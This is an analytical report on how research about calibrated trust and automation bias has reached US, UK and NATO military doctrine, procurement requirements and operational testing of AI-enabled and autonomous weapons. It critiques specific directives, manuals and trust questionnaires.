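RUSI's approach and the case for human control differ less than they seem to. A commander who can challenge the software, and change the outcome by doing so, has much of what Boardman and Butcher meant by control, and HFM-330 also considers the organisation, not only the machine. The two approaches differ on what to do when software works faster than anyone can follow. The case for control implies slowing the software or narrowing its task until someone can answer for the result, while RUSI would rather change the headquarters. For a logistics plan that staff can revise the next morning, RUSI probably has the better argument. Its argument is much weaker for an attack, because a reorganised headquarters that notices the mistake an hour later cannot help the people in the tunnel.

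## How far the findings reached doctrine

RUSI proposes changing the headquarters to deal with software that outpaces its commanders. Armed forces make such changes partly through doctrine, their official guidance on how to operate, which shapes what instructors teach and what staffs rehearse.

Official documents often use the word "trust", so its appearance is weak evidence that a finding reached doctrine. A finding has reached doctrine if an official text states it accurately and uses it as the basis for an instruction to a unit. One lesson of the Patriot shootings, for example, is that the level of trust suited to a missile barrage is too high when friendly aircraft are flying. A text that instructed operators to trust their systems would fail this test. Advice to match their trust to the situation would reflect the finding accurately but would not specify what a crew should do. A text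 would pass if it instructed crews to approve each engagement by hand, and check the track against the flight schedule, whenever friendly aircraft are in range.

The rank of the text also matters. Forces expect commanders to follow doctrine unless they have good reason not to. Concept notes explore how a force might fight in future, and doctrine notes offer early guidance on new subjects. Both rank below doctrine proper.

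### The US Air Force's doctrine note

In April 2025 the US Air Force published Doctrine Note 25-1, *Artificial Intelligence*, which makes human-machine teaming the service's approach to AI. The note is "not directive" by its own description. The Air Force's *New artificial intelligence doctrine guides future warfighting* presented the note as "timely guidance" and a reference for operational and strategic planning.

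Three of its statements closely resemble lines of laboratory research:

| Statement in the note | Research it resembles | Support from that research |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability build confidence | Displays that show a machine's reasoning | Mixed: a useful explanation can lower confidence |
| Training people and machines as a unit builds mental models | Simulated drone crews and studies of human teams | Fairly good for coordination |
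| Predictability and "directability" enhance trust | The Defense Science Board's barriers to trust and the interviews about Auto GCAS | Plausible, but nobody has isolated the effect |

The first statement treats a possible side effect as the purpose. In one of the RoboLeader experiments, the group that caught the most mistakes trusted the software least. A squadron that followed the note literally might choose the display that pilots found most reassuring.

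The statement about training is the soundest. A mental model is a person's working idea of how something behaves. The National Academies explain that team members who share such models can anticipate one another's needs, and coordination training did help the simulated drone crews. However, a useful model has to include the ways a machine fails, and pilots who train for a week with a drone that behaves perfectly will form a confident model without learning about those failures, which they most need to understand.

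Predictability is a good reason to trust a machine only if it predictably does the right thing. A drone that always mistakes tractors for tanks is predictable, but an operator who knows this should trust it less over farmland. Directability is valuable in that case because the operator can send the drone elsewhere, whether or not this changes their trust in it.

The note's three statements resemble the research, but its writers may not have used the experiments, since ideas such as predictability and directability had circulated in Pentagon studies since at least 2016. The statements describe what builds trust but give a squadron no instructions, so even the well-supported one about training does not meet the test.

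### Britain's concept note

Britain's main document, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18, 2018), is seven years older and shows more of its sources. It is meant to guide the development of future forces and help frame policy up to 2035, rather than to instruct crews. The ministry recommends it to anyone who wants to understand how AI, robotics and data could change conflict.

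The chapter on teaming cites Hawley's 2017 paper *Patriot Wars* and Dstl's work on variable autonomy to support its claim that people must be well integrated into combat systems to guard against catastrophic errors. It also warns against automating whatever one can and leaving people to do the rest, which is roughly what Patriot's designers had done. The chapter therefore includes Hawley's lesson about design but only part of his lesson about personnel, since it calls for demanding training but not for keeping crews in post long enough to become expert.

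The note rightly ties each figure for how many machines one operator can handle to a particular task. It describes trials by Dstl and the company QinetiQ in 2016, in which operators could engage with up to four or five systems at once, provided that none needed concentrated attention. Operators could keep watching video from four drones that circled areas of interest, but flying one drone through difficult terrain took an operator's whole attention and left the other drones unwatched. The note adds that operators have controlled swarms of 80 or more when the swarm appeared to them as a single object. It does not report how many machine errors the operators caught.

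Its advice on changing levels of automation is less complete. It recommends that busy operators hand low-risk tasks to machines, with automatic alerts to call them back in time. This safeguard depends on operators responding to the alerts, and the Illinois students responded slowly after many false alarms. The chapter does not discuss false alarms. The note does cite an earlier conference paper by two of the same researchers, Dixon and Wickens, but on a different point, that trust falls and workload rises when a large group of machines becomes less reliable.

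On trust itself, the note lists four influences and names no source for them. People tend to trust a system more if they:

- understand how it works
- can predict what it will do
- often see it working well
- are using it in a suitable context.

The first three fit what the test pilots said about Auto GCAS, but they describe what makes people comfortable, and an operator can become comfortable with a machine just because it has not failed yet. Context comes closest to calibration. The writers compare it to driving more carefully on an icy road and say people routinely make such adjustments. That is too hopeful, because drivers can see ice and feel the tyres slip, while the Patriot crews had no comparable warning.

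In the note's strongest passage, the writers say AI could filter information until only one decision looks rational, creating "the illusion of a human made decision". Boardman and Butcher made a similar point about the freedom to choose a year later. The note's remedies are standards, certification and ways to demonstrate accountability, all of which fall to headquarters and regulators. It gives officers no procedure for finding alternatives they suspect a planning aid has hidden.

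The note predicts that the more a force trusts its AI, the less digital connection it will demand to keep control. This would be reasonable if the trust were based on testing, since a machine that reliably handles a task needs less supervision. But planners who applied the prediction literally could do harm, because a force that overestimated its robots would also buy a weaker radio link and might be unable to stop them when they went wrong.

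The note also covers only narrow AI, software made for specific tasks, and accepts that its conclusions would no longer hold as machines approached general ability. Language models already fit that definition less well. *Decision-making* (Walker and Smeddle, 2024), from the ministry's concepts centre, returns to how people teamed with machines make decisions. The centre released it unedited, as the fourth of five information notes preparing for a new joint concept note on command and control, so it has even less authority than the 2018 document.

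### The British Army on too much trust

The British Army's *Approach to Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2022) gives the clearest warning in any of these documents, that trust "must be optimised rather than simply maximised". Operators who trust a system too much come to depend on it even though they may not fully understand or agree with it, while too little trust wastes a capable machine. These problems are close to the misuse and disuse that Lee and See described in 2004. The document acknowledges help from Dstl and several other organisations but does not attribute this passage to any research.

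The definition of too much trust is slightly wrong because it leaves out how well the machine performs in the situation, which is what matters. F-16 pilots could have good reason to rely on Auto GCAS without understanding all its calculations. An officer could also be wrong to rely on a planning aid despite understanding it thoroughly and agreeing with it.

Elsewhere the document returns to the aim of raising trust. A chart of how human-machine teams will develop is labelled "Trust grows with technology", and according to the accompanying text, people will cede more control as both increase. In the vision for 2035, soldiers have "genuine trust" in their machines. The document also calls for protecting systems from attack so that people's trust in them does not erode. Preventing attacks is sensible, but soldiers ought to lose trust in a robot quickly if an enemy has corrupted its data.

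Soldiers would struggle to act on the warning because the Army's programme sets no measure of whether trust is too high or too low. The Army planned to equip a light brigade with robots by 2025, whole brigade combat teams by 2030 and a division by 2035. The programme includes trustworthy interfaces, explainable AI and early attention to human factors, and the Army promises to judge progress by measurable operational advantage. But a brigade could meet every milestone with crews who accepted nearly all of their robots' mistakes. The document is labelled a draft, although it sets direction for the Army's equipment and structure.

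### NATO's command centres

NATO's centres of excellence advise the alliance and develop ideas but do not command its forces. Two of them, one for command and control and one for air power, worked with researchers from the Dutch defence ministry and the Swedish defence research agency FOI on how headquarters should use AI. In *Finding Pathways for Human-Machine Teaming in Command and Control*, Saylam, Bakx and colleagues drew on published research, existing doctrine, interviews, and cases such as Ukraine's Delta battlefield information system. They say they are not offering a "prescriptive blueprint". The experts they interviewed all came from the command-and-control centre that led the study, so the interviews are a weak check on its conclusions.

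The study includes several findings that other documents omit. NATO C2COE's *Finding Pathways for Human-Machine Teaming in Command and Control at operational level*, an account of a workshop on the paper, lists seven recommendations. These include that staff learn enough about the whole system to challenge a machine's output, keep practising skills that the machine has taken over, and train in realistic rather than ideal settings. Continued practice addresses the problem Hawley's team described in 2005.

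The researchers also recommend preventing "over-alignment", in which people and software come to think alike, through regular outside checks on the AI and varied scenarios. This is a useful addition to the trust research, because a person who shares the software's blind spots cannot catch the resulting errors, however carefully they check. The workshop account is less specific, but a headquarters might, for instance, have one cell plan without the software once a month and compare the results.

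The participants, who worked in groups of four or six, centred their discussion on trust. They thought it takes time and has to be built deliberately, and they wanted AI to be trustworthy, or at least to "feel trustworthy". Feeling trustworthy is the wrong target, since software can feel that way because it is fluent. JAPCC's *Advancing Human–Machine Teaming* (2025), the air power centre's own description of the study, puts more weight on protecting human expertise and accountability. A follow-up paper, *Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (2026), lists culture, knowledge of the system, trust and training as what makes teaming possible. These ideas are still only suggestions, though NATO commanders may adopt them.

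### Soldiers and robots in US Army doctrine

The US Army has moved quickly towards mixed units. The Army's *Human-Machine Integration* describes formations that combine soldiers with robotic and autonomous vehicles, and The Washington Times (2025) reported plans to field the first such platoons by 2027, in which robots would make first contact with the enemy. The meaning of "integration" is still unsettled. An article in the Army's Protection Professional Bulletin objects that one account of it mostly covers connections between systems and "omits the human element".

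The current version of Field Manual 3-0, the Army's main doctrine on operations, tells units to make contact with "sensors, unmanned systems, or the smallest element possible", according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Army Rewrites Drone Doctrine Force-Wide as “Drone Dominance” Becomes Priority*. This clear and sensible instruction comes from the need to protect troops, since losing a robot is better than losing a soldier. But it also makes troops depend on what the robot reports, and it does not establish how much they should trust those reports.

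The right amount of trust in such a report can vary greatly even if the robot does not change. Suppose a robot detects 80 percent of ambushes and never raises a false alarm. In a district where 10 of 100 streets contain an ambush, it finds eight and reports the other 92 streets clear. Two of those 92 reports, or about 2 percent, are wrong. In a district where 50 of 100 streets contain an ambush, it finds 40 and reports 60 streets clear, and ten of those reports, or about 17 percent, are wrong. A platoon that learned to rely on the robot in the first district would be much more likely to meet an ambush on a "clear" street in the second. Under doctrine that passed the test, the platoon leader would get a second look before entering a "clear" street in the more dangerous district.

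Such guidance may come later, because the Army's doctrine director has said that fielding comes first and doctrine follows. The U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance’* describes manuals in preparation on using small drones and defending against them. New manuals on technique also prompt the doctrine staff to re-examine broader ones, so a finding about robot crews could enter a specialised manual first and reach the broader ones later. The disadvantage is that soldiers form habits with a machine before anyone has written down how much to rely on it.

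### What was lost on the way

The finding that transparency can fail was one of the two least reflected in doctrine. Official texts ask for explainable AI as though any explanation helped, but in the experiments the benefit depended on what the display showed and what the operator could check. A document covering every machine in a service cannot specify how a route planner should show the age of a report, and that detail belongs in the planner's requirements. But the official texts could have included a sentence warning that an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

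The second finding is that trust can be too high. The British Army gives this warning and the NATO researchers come close to it, but the Air Force's doctrine note leaves out automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The note also lacks the term "calibrated trust", although the U.S. Department of Defense, which includes the Air Force, had used it two months earlier in *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testers.

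Evidence of overreliance on AI was also available in the services' own colleges. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article published by the Army War College, reviews evidence that people often accept the output of generally reliable models even when they know the models sometimes fail. It cites Zerilli and colleagues' argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention.

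A highly reliable system can still be safer than a less reliable one, even if its operator gets bored and misses most of its errors. Suppose one system is right in 99 cases out of 100 and its bored operator catches a tenth of its errors. On average, 0.9 errors per 100 cases get through. If another system is right in 80 cases and its wary operator catches four-fifths of the errors, four get through. But if the first system's accuracy falls to 80 percent in unfamiliar territory and its operator still catches only a tenth of the errors, 18 get through. Doctrine therefore needs to tell units when to become suspicious of a system that has worked well, which is harder to write than general encouragement or caution.

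The documents were meant to get forces to adopt AI sooner, and they treated distrust as the obstacle, which probably explains some of the omissions. Findings that encourage adoption are also easier to summarize than a finding that an explanation helped on one map but not on another.

### Leaders' statements in 2026

Public discussion of the Air Force's plans has mostly concerned raising trust, as in Tucker's report on making leaders and operators "comfortable" with AI agents. In *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026), former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall presented simulations and exercises as key to trust between operators and the drones that will fly beside crewed fighters. The article's summary uses the word "boosting", which may be the newspaper's word and not Kendall's. Simulations could just as well lower trust where a drone deserves less of it, if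 someone programs the drone to fail.

Kendall was blunter a few days earlier. Stassis (2026), in *‘Let the AI do it’*, reported that the former secretary compared machines with human operators and favoured the machines. He may well be right for some tasks, but comparing the two does not show how well a person supervises a machine, or how often the person would catch its mistakes.

Industry has its own reasons to want more trust. At an Air Force conference in September, Michael Hiatt, the chief technology officer of Epirus, which sells counter-drone systems, called for "building that trust" in systems that give airmen only seconds to respond. Barrett (2026) reported in *‘It’s not science fiction’* that Hiatt expects people to begin inside the decision loop and eventually to start it and then stand outside. The short response time is a real problem, but it is also a reason to settle before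 an attack how far to rely on the weapon, since nobody will be able to judge it during one.

Vice President JD Vance gave the opposite warning in May, telling graduating Air Force cadets not to "submit" to AI, according to Stassis (2026), in *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*. He at least acknowledged that people can defer too much, but his warning alone is no better calibrated than a call for more trust, because a pilot who refused to submit to Auto GCAS while losing consciousness could die.

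The statement closest to calibration came from Major General Luke Cropsey, head of the Air Force's battle-management programmes. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Cropsey favoured restricting AI at first to narrow uses, where operators have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like and can second-guess the software. This ties reliance to people's ability to check the results, as the experiments suggest it should. That link will become harder to maintain as the Air Force applies the software to problems too large for anyone's intuition, which are the ones it most wants help with.

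The Air Force will soon have another chance to pass the findings on. In May 2026 its most senior enlisted leader, Chief Master Sergeant David Wolfe, announced training to give everyone in the service basic AI literacy, including for uses that nobody has yet worked out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CMSAF* reported no start date. A general course could show airmen how many planted errors they accept from software that is usually right, though it cannot teach them how far to trust a particular targeting aid.

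## How far the findings reached procurement requirements and testing

How far an airman should trust a particular targeting aid depends largely on how its supplier built it, and suppliers build what their contracts specify. Requirements have to come before the equipment, although the US Army's director of doctrine has said that doctrine can follow it. Testers check the finished equipment against the requirements, so a research finding that nobody turns into a requirement is unlikely to affect the design.

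### Why trust is hard to require

A programme office can hold a supplier to a reliability figure, such as a sensor finding 95 percent of vehicles in daylight, or require a display function, such as showing the age of each report. Engineers can check both before any soldier uses the equipment. But an operator's trust also depends on training, experience with other machines and colleagues' stories, and the supplier controls little of this. Trust "is not an innate trait of the system", according to an earlier Center for Naval Analyses report quoted in *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021).

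According to Konaev and colleagues, engineers usually get round the problem by specifying features that should encourage well-founded trust. In a convoy that mixes crewed and uncrewed trucks, for instance, a soldier needs to know what an uncrewed truck will do when it meets an obstacle. A contract can require the truck's software to explain this in plain language, and testers can check the explanations. But the software could pass that test without improving anyone's decisions. In one RoboLeader experiment, adding the age of a report to the explanation led people to accept more wrong advice.

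Requiring that users trust a system would be a bad idea even if testers could measure trust perfectly, because a supplier could meet the requirement with a confident tone and a demonstration in which nothing went wrong.

The F-16's collision-avoidance system is a better model. Its developers turned pilots' dislike of needless recoveries into the 1.5-second limit, which engineers could test, instead of requiring pilots to trust the system. That limit guarded against disuse, but the developers had no similar limit for misuse, such as pilots flying lower because they have the system.

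### Rewriting "operators shall trust the system"

Suppose an air force wants a gun that protects an airfield from drones. Its software labels each approaching drone as hostile or friendly, and the gun fires at any drone labelled hostile after 15 seconds unless the operator stops it. A draft requirement reads "operators shall trust the system". The three statements below, which use invented figures, replace it with requirements that testers can check.

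| What the force wants | Testable statement | Result of an imagined trial |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | When the gun rightly labels a drone hostile, trained operators let it fire at least 95 percent of the time | 922 of 950 (97 percent): pass |
| Correct rejection | When the gun wrongly labels a friendly drone hostile, they order it to stop at least 80 percent of the time | 45 of 50 (90 percent): pass |
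| Time to intervene | At least 90 percent of those stop orders come within 10 seconds, which leaves the gun 5 seconds to respond | 38 of 45 (84 percent): fail |

The first two statements are useful only together, because an operator who never intervenes scores 100 percent on correct acceptance and one who stops every engagement scores 100 percent on correct rejection.

In the imagined trial, 25 operators each see 40 drones that the gun has labelled hostile. Two of each operator's 40 are friendly, which gives the trial the 50 errors it needs. The errors are spread this thinly because operators who see a mistake every few minutes start looking for the next one. If operators really caught only 80 percent of errors, they would catch 45 or more out of 50 slightly less than 5 percent of the time, so 45 is the lowest score that supports the requirement at the usual level of confidence. Showing the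 50 errors to only two operators would give much weaker evidence, since one careless person could decide the result.

The gun fails the time requirement, so the air force knows to look at the stop control, the alert or the 15-second delay. It may still have trouble making the supplier pay for the repair. The supplier can argue, perhaps correctly, that poor air force training made the operators slow. A contract can reduce this dispute, but not remove it, by fixing the length of the training course, requiring the supplier to write it, and letting the testers choose ordinary operators. The remaining room for dispute is probably one reason programme offices prefer requirements that apply to the equipment alone.

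### The American rule on autonomous weapons

The most important American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), issued in 2023 to replace a 2012 version. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", make clear which actions belong to the operator and which to the system, give "transparent feedback on system status", and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

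The services must also certify that they have trained their operators, and must review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. This comes close to what the Patriot inquiry recommended, although the directive leaves out expert instructors and longer postings.

The directive does not set a standard for operators' trust. Its phrase "sufficient confidence" refers to confidence that the weapon will work as intended, which the Pentagon gains from testing, training and doctrine. But the directive also requires AI in weapons to comply with the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI. One tenet of that strategy is to "ensure warfighter trust" through training, testing, monitoring and user feedback. These measures are sensible, but the wording makes trust itself the goal.

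Autonomous weapons outside certain exempt categories need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials must verify that the service has demonstrated that the interface and training allow operators to exercise appropriate judgement. A trial like the one with the airfield gun would be a natural way to demonstrate this, but the directive does not require one or set a minimum score. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

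Two of the exemptions matter for the research on trust. One covers weapons that defend a base, under an operator's supervision, against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. A Patriot battery that protects a base from missiles probably qualifies. The type of weapon that prompted the Army's research on trust could therefore be exempt from the senior review, though not from the rules on design, training and testing.

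The other exemption covers "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Software may find the targets, rank them and decide when to fire, as long as the operator controls the selection. The Pentagon thus classifies a weapon by who formally selects the target. In the worst RoboLeader condition, people made the final decision but still accepted more than half of the wrong recommendations. A weapon would still be exempt if its operator approved whatever the software ranked first, without adding much judgement.

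### A revision ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The Washington think tank CSIS's paper *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should count targeting software as a weapon system if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether or not it is inside a munition. That would make it harder to overlook software that directs many drones from a command post. It would not by itself close the gap over semi-autonomous weapons, because software that waits for an operator's approval would still fall outside the definition.

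The deadline fell in early September. In the week before it, *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, favoured building human control into the systems over refining the definition. The Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the 2023 version in mid-August, and no replacement appears to be public as of early December.

The Senate's defence bill would write some of the directive's testing protocols into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but its text did not explain what that judgement would involve. If the phrase became law undefined, it would be harder to ignore than it is in the directive but no easier to test.

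### What operational testers must evaluate

American forces test new equipment in stages. Developmental testers check during design whether it meets its specification, and operational testers later check whether ordinary units can use it in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, governs operational tests of AI. It requires each programme's test plan to include a strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming, and calls for tests to draw on "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments" of operators.

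The manual also lists what testers should examine about how people and machines work together. Besides usability, accuracy and response time, the list includes whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, even when it operates outside its expected limits. It also includes users' ability to "recognize and react to unexpected" behaviour in time to prevent harm, and "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system".

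The item on unexpected behaviour is the most useful, because testers could measure it directly by planting errors and counting how many the users catch. The item on confidence is the weakest, because as written, a crew that was confident in a bad system would satisfy it. The wording also implies that the system has confidence in the user, which makes sense only for a machine that estimates what its operator can manage. The manual sets no threshold for any of these items and names no questionnaire, so a test team could meet its obligation with a planted-error trial or with a few interviews.

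The manual's main limitation is that it concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. It does mention that test plans should allow for hallucinations, a typical fault of generative models. Aids built on language models need testing for over-reliance at least as much as vehicle detectors do.

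Calibrated trust, the term the laboratories prefer, appears in a lower-ranking document, the guidebook for developmental testers that the U.S. Department of Defense issued in February 2025. The guidebook lists it with human-systems integration, emergent behaviour and human-machine teaming among the areas where testing is critical to avoid costly rework. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, instructions and manuals set out what the department requires, while guidebooks give practitioners detail on how to do it. A programme manager can therefore skip the guidebook's advice on calibrated trust more easily than the manual's vaguer item on confidence.

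In September 2025, the Department of Defense published a companion guidebook, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*. It covers the difficulty of testing systems that remove human operators or greatly reduce their role. Testing for over-reliance is more important in such systems because their operators get little practice at noticing errors.

### Which rules reflect the research

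The provisions in the directive and the manual do not cite any experiments, so the best available evidence that research influenced them is how closely their content matches a finding. Some match closely, while others have only a word in common with the research.

| Provision | Closest research | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Directive: show which actions belong to the operator and which to the system | Lyons's account of transparency in teams | Close |
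| Directive: feedback on system status | Level 1 of the Army laboratory's transparency model | Partial: reasons and predictions are missing |
| Directive: operators understand the system's limits in realistic conditions | Patriot inquiry | Close on knowledge, silent on expertise |
| Manual: users can predict and interpret the system's actions | Situation awareness and transparency experiments | Close |
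| Manual: users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour | Studies that count how many machine errors people accept | Close, but without a measure or a threshold |
| Manual: confidence between user and system | Trust questionnaires | Vocabulary only |
| Guidebook: calibrated trust | Lee and See's definition, and most later work | The right term, in optional guidance |

The directive also requires technology that "relevant personnel" can understand and audit, which goes beyond displaying the system's status. But those personnel might be engineers who examine a failure the following week, while an operator with 15 seconds to decide needs to see the reason on the screen at the time.

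A close match between a rule and a finding does not prove that the rule came from the research. Engineers have long known that operators need to know what a machine is doing, and the Pentagon's advisers had repeated the point in several studies of autonomy. The absence of a finding is better evidence of how far the research reached. Neither the directive nor the manual warns that an explanation can make people accept wrong advice, or requires testers to compare how often people accept right and wrong recommendations.

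Some of the testing literature also treats trust as a way to get equipment accepted. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, a 2023 report for the Air Force, considers how trust, justified confidence and trustworthiness help gain users' "buy-in". Justified confidence is a better aim for a test than buy-in, because it requires evidence about the machine and some equipment deserves to be rejected.

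### Human-factors rules in both countries

Both countries also have older rules on designing equipment around its users, which apply to far more than AI. In the United States, Instruction 5000.95, issued in 2022, requires programme managers to plan for human systems integration. This part of procurement covers operators' numbers, skills, training, workload and safety, as well as the design of the equipment. Hawley's lessons from Patriot fit this instruction best, because it treats training and staffing as parts of the system. However, it mainly places duties on government managers, who do not control how long crews stay in post.

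Programme offices put MIL-STD-1472, a design standard the Pentagon last fully revised in 2020, into contracts to regulate features such as the size of controls, the legibility of displays and the loudness of alarms. An inspector can measure the height of a letter on a screen, so the supplier has little room to dispute whether it complies. The findings on false alarms and transparency are harder to express as measurable requirements. For example, a standard can't fix how many false alarms are acceptable, because that varies with the mission.

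Britain divides the work in a similar way. Joint Service Publication 936, issued in 2024, sets the Ministry of Defence's internal rules for "dependable" AI and puts its ethical principles for AI into practice. Defence Standard 00-251 covers human factors integration, and project teams tailor its requirements to each contract. "Dependable" is a better word for a rule than "trusted" because it describes the machine, and a project team can demand evidence of dependability. But a dependable machine still makes some errors, and the team has to find out separately whether operators catch them. A British version of the airfield-gun requirement would most naturally belong in a contract that tailors Standard 00-251, since that would bind the supplier directly.

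### A questionnaire for operational testers

Operational testers usually have a few days with a unit and little time for forms. Heather Wojton and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that supports the Pentagon's test office, therefore developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which takes a minute or two to complete. Its nine statements cover how well users understand the system and how well it performs. Wojton and colleagues published an initial validation in 2020, and two researchers published another validation study in 2022.

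Scoring performance and understanding separately helps testers distinguish problems that a single trust score would hide. Users who rate a machine's performance highly but their understanding of it poorly may be relying on a machine whose limits they do not know, and the remedy is training. If they understand the machine well but rate its performance poorly, the machine itself may need work.

TOAST is probably the clearest case of a research method reaching the people who test equipment. Like other questionnaires, it records only what users say, so it cannot measure calibration by itself. The operational test manual does not require TOAST, so test teams decide whether to use it.

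### The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation

In 2023 the Pentagon's research office and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to fill the gap that TOAST leaves. There were no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI at the time, according to Carnegie Mellon's *SEI and DoD Center to Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*. CaTE was to develop methods for making sure that AI systems are reliable and trustworthy before troops receive them.

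A behavioural laboratory at the Army's Armaments Center in New Jersey handled the research on armed systems. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events with 114 soldiers, most of them infantry.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top war game | 13 | Planned attacks with no robots, then with those expected by 2030 and 2040 |
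| Drone demonstration | 10 | Watched four types of drone, some with live munitions, and heard why they failed |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Fought with a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Trained on new systems, then used them against other troops over three weeks |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used the four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
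| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones (18 soldiers) or fired the robot's gun (6) |

The team thought existing questionnaires, including TOAST, were too general for weapons. Researchers had also validated them mainly on civilians and on young service members with little field experience. The new survey asked soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as staying concealed, giving covering fire and avoiding friendly fire. A major and a sergeant first class helped write the survey. Soldiers gave ratings from 1 to 5, answered true-or-false questions and briefly explained their answers.

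The survey did not work as intended. The team analysed answers from three of the events to see which questions went together, and found four groups. Three covered whether the machine functions and follows the plan, whether it is dangerous or negligent, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because it contained positive questions about trust that counted in the negative direction. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", and suspected that some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

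The result is useful and honestly reported, but the analysis is weak. The three events involved only 67 soldiers, and the team gave out the survey several times at two of them. If the analysis included the repeated answers, some of the forms it counted came from the same soldiers and were not independent. The soldiers had also used different machines, so the groups of questions may partly reflect differences between a drone and a four-legged robot.

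The live-fire event came closest to a proper test of calibration. The team divided the drone operators into three groups whose drones succeeded at different rates, to see whether trust follows performance. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six soldiers aligned the gun's sights and completed a round of practice. Soldiers who had watched this had good reason to trust the equipment less, but the paper reports no trust scores.

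It also gives no figures for how often soldiers relied on the machines, although the team recorded reliance in the virtual environment. In 2025 the team was still collecting and analysing data, and expected future funding to support its interpretation. CaTE has separately produced a guidebook on developing and testing autonomous weapons, but it has not yet given testers a validated way to measure soldiers' trust in an armed robot, let alone a score that a contract could require.

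The recordings may prove more useful than the survey. Researchers spent a month with units, using body cameras and audio recorders to follow soldiers as they trained, planned, fought and reviewed what had happened. The team built errors from the earlier exercises into the virtual environment. Future testers could do the same to plant realistic mistakes, which is better than inventing them.

### How much research mentions trust

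Progress has been slow partly because little research addressed trust directly. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University examined descriptions of the US military's science and technology programmes. It found the word "trust" in 18 of 789 research components related to autonomy (about 2 percent) and in 11 of 287 related to AI (about 4 percent).

These figures show how often the descriptions used the word "trust", so they are a rough guide to how much work there was. They could miss a project on false alarms or transparency from which a designer could learn a lot about trust, and include one on "trusted" computer chips that has nothing to do with operators. The count also dates from around 2021, does not weight projects by size, and does not cover contracts for finished equipment.

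CSET offers two explanations for the low numbers. The first is that technology had moved faster than research on how people work with it. The second is that trust is hard to define and measure, so developers concentrated on making systems transparent, explainable and reliable. That explanation fits the procurement rules, which are also most specific about features of the machine. Konaev and colleagues think this engineering is necessary but not sufficient, and recommend more experiments under operational conditions. Programme offices may hesitate to pay for these experiments because they can damage equipment, as happened to the drones at the live-fire event.

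### Requirements for drone wingmen

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft would be an obvious place to apply the research, since pilots will have to supervise several of these drones while flying their own aircraft. The Air Force appears to have published no requirement for the programme on pilots' trust or human-machine teaming, but it keeps many combat aircraft requirements secret, so this is only weak evidence that none exists. Either way, the operational test manual would call for a teaming evaluation in the programme's test plan.

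The weapons directive sets some requirements for the armed versions. If the pilot selects each target, the drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, but its interface must still show its status and let the pilot switch functions off. The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft, although a drone carrying only sensors could still lead a pilot to attack a friendly aircraft by reporting it as hostile.

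The Air Force could base a useful requirement on the simulator study in which 13 fighter pilots had to work out which of four drones was faulty. Pilots would have to identify a faulty drone within a set time, stop relying on it, and keep using the other three. Testers would need to include flights with no faulty drone, because a pilot who suspected every drone would also identify the faulty one.
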